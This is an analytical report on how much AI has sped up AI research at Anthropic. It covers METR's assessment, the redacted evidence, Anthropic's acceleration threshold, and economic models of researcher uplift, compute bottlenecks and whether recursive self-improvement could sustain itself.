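With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so 52-fold is not a speedup of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, but it covers only work with a fixed goal and an automatic check.

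A more open-ended project studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Those hours are roughly ten times what two people work in a week, but the agents could work in parallel. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

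Anthropic also tested a small part of research judgement, choosing what to try next. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025.

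The choice of moments favours the models, because the researcher had made a mistake in all of them. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If those two rates held generally, researchers would have to make mistakes in more than two thirds of their decisions for Mythos Preview's choices to be better than theirs half the time (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). The improvement between models is evidence of progress, but it does not show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers.

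Anthropic argues that progress could speed up even if Claude never develops good research judgement. Ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude does this kind of work well, but people still have to decide which experiments are worth the computing power. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than it can pursue, much like the scientists whose backlogs of untested hypotheses grew.

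### AI-led research and computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measurements that AI developers could publish regularly: how much AI R&D the AI performs itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This figure is more relevant to the forecast about automated research than the share of code Claude writes, because an engineer can direct a project in which Claude writes every line. However, *p* in Amdahl's law could be much higher than 26 per cent, because Claude can also speed up work that people lead.

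AI-driven work had a smaller share of computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that it accounted for about 12 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work accounted for about 6 per cent. One possible reason for the gap between 26 and 12 per cent is that people still lead the projects that need the most computing power. The figures also cover only one week, and one large experiment could change the shares considerably.

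There is less public evidence on OpenAI and Google DeepMind than on Anthropic. The figures OpenAI and Google published on their models' internal work measure the length of tasks, not the pace of research, and they implied much shorter time horizons than benchmarks did. That gap is a reason for caution about Anthropic too, since the main public measure of its progress is based on benchmarks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

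METR's staff assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

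The benchmark scores included models that Anthropic had not released. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR relied on these records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. These dates matter because a model can help with research for months before its public release, so release dates can be misleading about when progress happened.

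Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their judgement depended partly on evidence that the team could not publish.

The estimate that readers can examine most closely comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The acceleration is a ratio of two growth rates:

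acceleration = index points gained per year after October 2025 / index points gained per year before

METR's main estimate of the acceleration is 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. An acceleration of 1.9 would mean, for example, that the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. According to a statement quoted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), Anthropic appeared to have made "as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before.

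The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative analyses, such as those with different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. The conclusion also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

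Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. In the example above, an earlier rate of 13.6 points a year instead of 10 would reduce the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The figure of 1.4 therefore does not measure how much AI has sped up research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

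It is also unclear whether faster progress on these tasks extends to the rest of research. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven much of the improvement in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies find this method harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction. Progress on well-specified tasks could double while judgement improves much more slowly.

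### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They guessed that AI caused most of it by October 2026, perhaps about 80 per cent, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. With an 80 per cent share, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8 if the overall pace doubled, but by only 1.24 if the overall pace rose by a factor of 1.3. The uncertainty about the size of the acceleration therefore matters more than whether AI caused 70 or 90 per cent of it.

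The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

Staff also answered informal polls on Slack. In October, respondents estimated on average that the best model available inside the company let them do their own work about 12 times as fast. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence.

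| Figure for Anthropic | Period | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Spring 2026 against 2024 | Amount of code | 8 |
| Research staff poll | March 2026, with AI against without | Output on usual projects | 4 |
| Slack polls | October 2026, with AI | Speed at one's own work | About 12 |
| METR's judgement | October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 | Improvement of models on well-specified tasks | About 2 |

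A twelvefold gain in personal speed can coexist with a twofold gain in the pace of progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. The baselines also differ, since both staff questions concerned the total help people got from AI, while METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude Code. METR's estimate leaves out any help AI was already giving during that period, so the total R&D speed-up could be larger than the recent acceleration.

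*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent the pace from increasing further over the next year. This is compatible with Anthropic's complaint about code review, because a queue for review can reduce a gain without cancelling it.

Chan and Huamani quote METR's finding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon. The acceleration so far therefore comes mainly from people working with AI, and it does not show how fast research would go without human researchers.

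### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR could disclose the removals and explain whether a conclusion depended on the missing information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers accelerate.

Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing items. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, notes that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Readers can examine some of the evidence that progress sped up, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement about the cause and the absence of bottlenecks.

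The hidden evidence may not be conclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information.

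METR has some reasons to be accommodating. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR also openly criticised Anthropic's account of its progress and, according to Mowshowitz, published a conclusion that its team had not expected.

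METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The company's July figure of 6 per cent for safety work therefore comes from its own accounting.

### Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already found Anthropic's evidence inadequate earlier in the year. The company's February 2026 risk report argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D. METR agreed with this conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field, indicated that the model could not do so. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

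A survey of Anthropic's staff was one of the main weaknesses in the company's argument. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options, framing and reliance on self-estimates. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More importantly, its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially while people still do essential work, which a company could miss if it looks only for full automation.

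Readers could not see much of the other evidence either, even though it was not formally redacted. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished tests of research ability, internal monitoring for acceleration and the staff survey, of which it gave only a summary.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

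METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

### The acceleration threshold

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force from July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if it is plausible that the cause is AI automating the work rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

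In early November Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that it had already done so. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR's estimate does not exactly match the policy's definition. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If that rate was 20 per cent higher than METR's average, a doubling on METR's measure is only a 1.67-fold acceleration on the policy's. The rate could also have been lower than METR's average, since AI was already contributing in 2025. The policy also covers overall capabilities, while METR's main conclusion concerns well-specified tasks.

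Because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress, Anthropic could meet the threshold before its research had doubled in speed. Any company statement about the threshold may therefore be partly a forecast. It would come from people who can see the redacted evidence, but it would not independently confirm METR's estimate.

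## Economic models linking faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, yet METR judged that the company's AI models were improving only about twice as fast. Simple economic models can show how an eightfold increase in code might only double the pace of improvement. They can also show what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating without continually adding people and chips.

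### From code output to researcher uplift

Kwa (2026) treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The model is a Cobb-Douglas function. If code output rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β, where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa asked people what share seemed reasonable and chose one half, roughly the median answer. Eight times the code then gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

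The implied uplift depends heavily on the share of researchers' time that coding had taken. The same code output would imply an uplift of 1.9 if that share had been 30 per cent, and 4.3 if it had been 70 per cent.

The formula also contains an assumption about how far extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The higher σ is, the more easily one replaces the other, and Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1. For other values, researcher uplift U depends on coding uplift g as follows:

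U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

In this model, β is the share of research time initially spent coding, and σ measures how easily coding can substitute for other research work. When σ is 0, the model reduces to Amdahl's law. If β is 0.5, an eightfold coding uplift gives a researcher uplift of 1.8 when σ is 0 and 4.5 when σ is 2, so estimating researcher uplift from coding uplift requires knowing σ. Kwa instead starts from code output, which also reflects changes in how people spend their time, and the resulting estimate barely depends on σ.

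| σ | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend most of the time they save on that other work, so they would have needed an enormous coding uplift to produce eight times the code. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding and would have needed a much smaller uplift. The two effects nearly cancel, partly by luck. The cancellation is closest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²) and would be much weaker for a thirtyfold rise.

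An eightfold rise in code output is impossible in this model if σ is 0, because even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, and code output would double with it. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, since lower values imply that Anthropic's researchers now spend almost no time coding. But this assumes that they divide their time sensibly. If they don't, research may still need code and other work in nearly fixed proportions, and much of the extra code may have been a waste of time.

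### Wordy and barely useful code

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the same factor of 1.83, its real output has risen 4.4-fold instead of eightfold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1.

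AI also probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Allowing for this reduces the original estimate from 2.83 to 2.3–2.7, and allowing for wordiness as well reduces it to 1.8–2.1.

Wordier code probably does not explain most of the recent growth, though. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in early 2026 and eight times in the spring, and the newer models do not seem much wordier to Kwa.

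Some code also does what its author wanted but hardly helps the research. METR's staff, for instance, have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Suppose AI makes code 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is worth almost nothing. Then real output has risen 2.7-fold (8/3), and researcher uplift is only 1.6. People may also write more code because AI has made coding more fun.

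The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2 instead of 2.83. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Ryan Greenblatt put the uplift from Mythos Preview much lower, at about 1.55, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt called this a low-confidence guess and thought well-informed Anthropic staff would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to the 4 in the company's March poll.

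### From researcher uplift to AI progress

Faster researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Greenblatt's formula for the pace of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that get more out of the same computing power, is:

pace = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With experiment compute unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5.

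Kwa compares that 3.5 with Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but the threshold concerns AI progress overall. Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of overall progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. The overall pace is therefore

overall pace = 2/3 × algorithmic pace + 1/3

An uplift of 2.83 then makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast overall. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3.

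The exponents are also guesses. Greenblatt considers a labour weight of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice between them matters more than most of the arguments about code quality.

| Weight on labour | Overall pace at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's figure was much higher. When it released Mythos Preview, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. In the formula above, that implies a labour weight of only a quarter. Greenblatt was sceptical, and noted that under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling progress would take an uplift of about 8. Anthropic did not publish the details of its survey, so it may have meant something different by uplift.

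Making every researcher ten times as fast is worth much more than hiring ten times as many researchers, because the extra people would get in each other's way. This matters for forecasts that count millions of AI researchers, because many of those AIs would work in parallel.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

Cotra runs the calculation in the other direction, starting from METR's finding that progress roughly doubled. Training compute accounts for part of that progress, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress did, perhaps two to three times. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the uplift must be the square of that speedup, between 4 and 9.

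The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. An uplift that doubles the pace at first will not be enough to keep it doubled several months later. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about 10, while stressing that it could be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra's figure is far above Kwa's 2.5, but it is for the autumn and covers everything, while Kwa's is for spring 2026 and covers only help with coding. The October staff polls, which averaged about 12, are consistent with Cotra's figure but are only weak evidence for it.

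Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR found accelerations of 1.3 and 3 plausible too. Under Greenblatt's two-thirds share for algorithms and Cotra's equal weights, these imply uplifts of about 2 and 16, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

### How much credit belongs to computing power

METR's team guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share is below half. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, their employer has a strong incentive to give them K times as much experiment compute, since untested ideas are of little use. With Greenblatt's exponents, research then goes K times as fast:

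K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Faster labour accounts for 55 per cent of this gain, measured in doublings, and extra compute for 45 per cent. Labour therefore contributes 55 per cent of METR's 80 per cent, or 44 per cent of the acceleration.

The extra compute in this argument is inferred from Anthropic's incentives. If chips were expensive or hard to divert from other uses, the company may have added much less. At an uplift of 4, AI's share would fall below half only if the company had at least 2.8 times the experiment compute it would otherwise have had. The result also depends on the exponents. With a labour weight of 0.7, AI's share would be 56 per cent, although Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not require this particular equation.

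Josh You reports in Epoch AI's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures cover more than experiments, and rapid growth does not by itself explain an acceleration. If experiment compute was already quadrupling every year before October 2025, that growth was already contributing to the earlier pace.

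The split is also partly a matter of definition. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, AI led to both parts of the gain. The distinction is more useful for policy, since Tadepalli's account supports rules that restrict R&D compute, which could remove much of the gain even if AI kept improving.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing too, so a doubled pace does not show that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

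Whether this happens depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let A be the efficiency of the software, which determines how many AI researchers the chips can run, and let Q be the total research done so far. In suitable units, the definition of *r* means that

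A = Q^r

The amount of research done each month is proportional to the number of AI researchers, and so to A. Q therefore grows by Q^r a month, and its growth rate is Q^r/Q, or Q^(r − 1). The growth rate of A is *r* times as large:

growth rate of A = r × Q^(r − 1)

If *r* is greater than 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If *r* is less than 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

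Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If *r* is 0.8, the next four doublings take about 7, 8.5, 10 and 12 months. The software becomes 32 times as efficient in a little under four years, which is substantial progress for a fixed number of chips, but progress keeps slowing down. If *r* is 1.25, the next four doublings take about 5.2, 4.5, 4 and 3.4 months, and the same 32-fold gain takes less than two years.

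Taken literally, the second case leads to infinite efficiency after about 46 months. That is impossible, so the formula must stop applying at some point. For this reason, Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought include the distance to the limits of software in their model.

Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an explosion when *r* is 0.8. This differs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring one about. Full automation is also not necessary for an explosion in their model, since AI that only assists people can strengthen the feedback too.

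### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

The calculation above left out the computing power needed for experiments. If that is also fixed, and labour has Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The same derivation then gives 0.55 × *r* > 1, so *r* must exceed about 1.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for different elasticities of substitution. Their σ measures how well labour can replace experiment compute, whereas Kwa's measures how well code can replace other work.

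| σ between labour and experiment compute | Condition for an explosion with fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight > 1 |
| Below 1 | Progress would accelerate even with a constant human workforce |

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experiment compute, is below 1, a fixed amount of experiment compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then require each advance to make the next one so much easier that a human team of constant size could also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

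"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. That implies a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are good substitutes.

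But models were also growing, and an experiment close to the size of the best models became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at that size, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

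The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on σ inconclusive. They cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent.

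People who doubt that experiments are a bottleneck argue that a large AI workforce could choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given kind of experiment. Others respond that researchers eventually have to test ideas at full scale, which keeps growing.

Research by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, offers some support for the second view. It found that algorithmic progress raised training efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements help only at large scale, progress with a fixed number of chips would be slower than in the past. But companies may have found such improvements because they were looking for them, and might find others if they could not get more chips.

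METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year, but Anthropic can keep buying chips, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the supply were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Greenblatt's weights imply speedups of about 1.5, 1.4 and 2 times, respectively. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is close to zero, doubling either alone would help very little.

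### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) collects the main results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Eth and Davidson at Forethought put *r* between 1 and 4, based on how quickly efficiency had doubled in several fields. Ho and Whitfill published estimates with Epoch AI for language models and computer vision, and Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess.

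The last column of the table multiplies each central estimate by Greenblatt's labour weight, which gives the figure that must exceed 1 if experiment compute is fixed. This rough adjustment assumes that staff and experiment compute grew at similar rates in the past, as do Cunningham and colleagues.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Central value × 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.04 |
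| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.69 |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.66 |
| Tadepalli, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.59 |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.46 |
| Eth and Davidson, several fields | None given | 1–4 | None |

Most central values are a little above 1, so on these estimates an explosion is about as likely as not if AI labour is all that matters. If experiments need scarce compute, only one central value stays above the threshold, by a small margin. The disagreement about bottlenecks therefore matters at least as much as the disagreement about *r*.

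Tadepalli adds a second condition by separating efficiency, meaning how much research a chip can do on tasks AI has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves research limited by the tasks people still have to do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. In the simple model, by contrast, enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one, so a large crowd of first-year computer science students could eventually outdo the best AI researcher.

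Tadepalli measured capability by combining METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take. On those figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still have to do. The returns were estimated at 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency.

Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, and the model omits limits on experiment and training compute, which would make an explosion less likely. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other input.

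### How close the feedback is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes it easier to compare with company data. Doubling a model's effective training compute adds about 4.5 points. They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seemed to be growing about threefold a year. At that value, each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points. The process sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort again, so each point must add roughly 15 per cent to research effort.

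For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, studies had not established that AI sped up engineers. If researcher uplift then rose from 1 to 4, the figure in Anthropic's staff poll, the average gain was about 9 per cent per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is very likely too high. The estimate also treats labour as the only input. With Greenblatt's labour weight, research effort rose only 2.1-fold, or about 5 per cent per point.

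The recent figure may be much higher than this average. Anthropic's code output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and spring 2026, which means much of the gain came near the end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is also uncertain, and Whitfill and Cunningham described the calibration as "very loose" in a note for METR (2026). They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cited a 2026 estimate of a tenfold annual gain. Using that estimate and leaving the other inputs unchanged would raise *r* to about 2.1 (ln 10/ln 3) and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the current gain. But if research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI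 reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even if the condition holds, the acceleration may not last. If training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, by Amdahl's law. Some programs are also close to their limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast.

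The acceleration could also be limited to easily checked tasks, which include much of the work of improving algorithms. But better AI also brings in money that companies can spend on more chips, which could add to the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback through the economy to be slower.

Cotra points out that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That requires the feedback to exceed the threshold and stay above it, and the published data do not establish either.

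### Measured and assumed quantities

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code output per engineer | 8 times the old level | Anthropic's count, with no adjustment for quality |
| Share of time spent coding before AI | 0.5 | Assumption |
| σ between coding and other work | 0.5 to 2 | Assumption with little effect on the result |
| Labour's weight in algorithmic progress | 0.55 | Greenblatt's guess |
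| Algorithms' share of AI progress | Two thirds | Greenblatt's guess |
| σ between labour and experiment compute | 2.58 or about 0 | Conflicting estimates from the same data |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 10 times a year | Outside estimates, with little data on models since 2024 |
| Growth in staff | 2 to 3 times a year | Total headcount, not only researchers |
| Capability gained per doubling of compute | 4.5 index points | Benchmark scores and estimates of training compute |
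| Research effort gained per index point | 9 per cent or less | Calculation from a staff poll |

Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of computing power on capability the best-measured part of their model. The effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part and matters most for the forecast. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide R&D spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how spending on each grows. Anthropic's figures for a single week in July help, but calculating a growth rate requires at least two such measurements.

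## Arguments from past forecasts to present ones

The economic models allow anything from steady progress to an explosion, depending on quantities that nobody has measured well, so people on both sides also argue from the history of software. To forecast from that history, they have to assume something about what AI has in common with earlier tools, and they mostly disagree about that assumption.

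### The argument that limits give way

The optimistic argument has three premises:

1. Experts predicted that program size, unreliability or a lack of programmers would limit software.
2. People got past those limits.
3. Scarce computing power, slow code review and weak research judgement are limits of the same kind.

The argument concludes that AI companies will get past these limits too. Anthropic reasons similarly about whether progress might stall. Its exponential trends could flatten into S-curves, perhaps because good judgement doesn't come from scaling or because chips and electricity run short. The company thinks this is unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, and it has not seen that curve bend. But an S-curve looks exponential until it bends, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.

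Premise 2 is only partly true. Programs grew far beyond the sizes that worried people in 1968, and employers found programmers, but some large one-off systems still fail in the same ways as such systems did then.

The best objection is that developers overcame past limits on software too slowly to set a precedent for compressing years of progress into months. The American computing workforce grew tenfold in 44 years, or about 5.4 per cent a year. Bernstein's measure of productivity grew by 12 per cent a year and probably overstates the gain. Together, these rates imply that the capacity to produce software grew by about 18 per cent a year, doubling roughly every four years.

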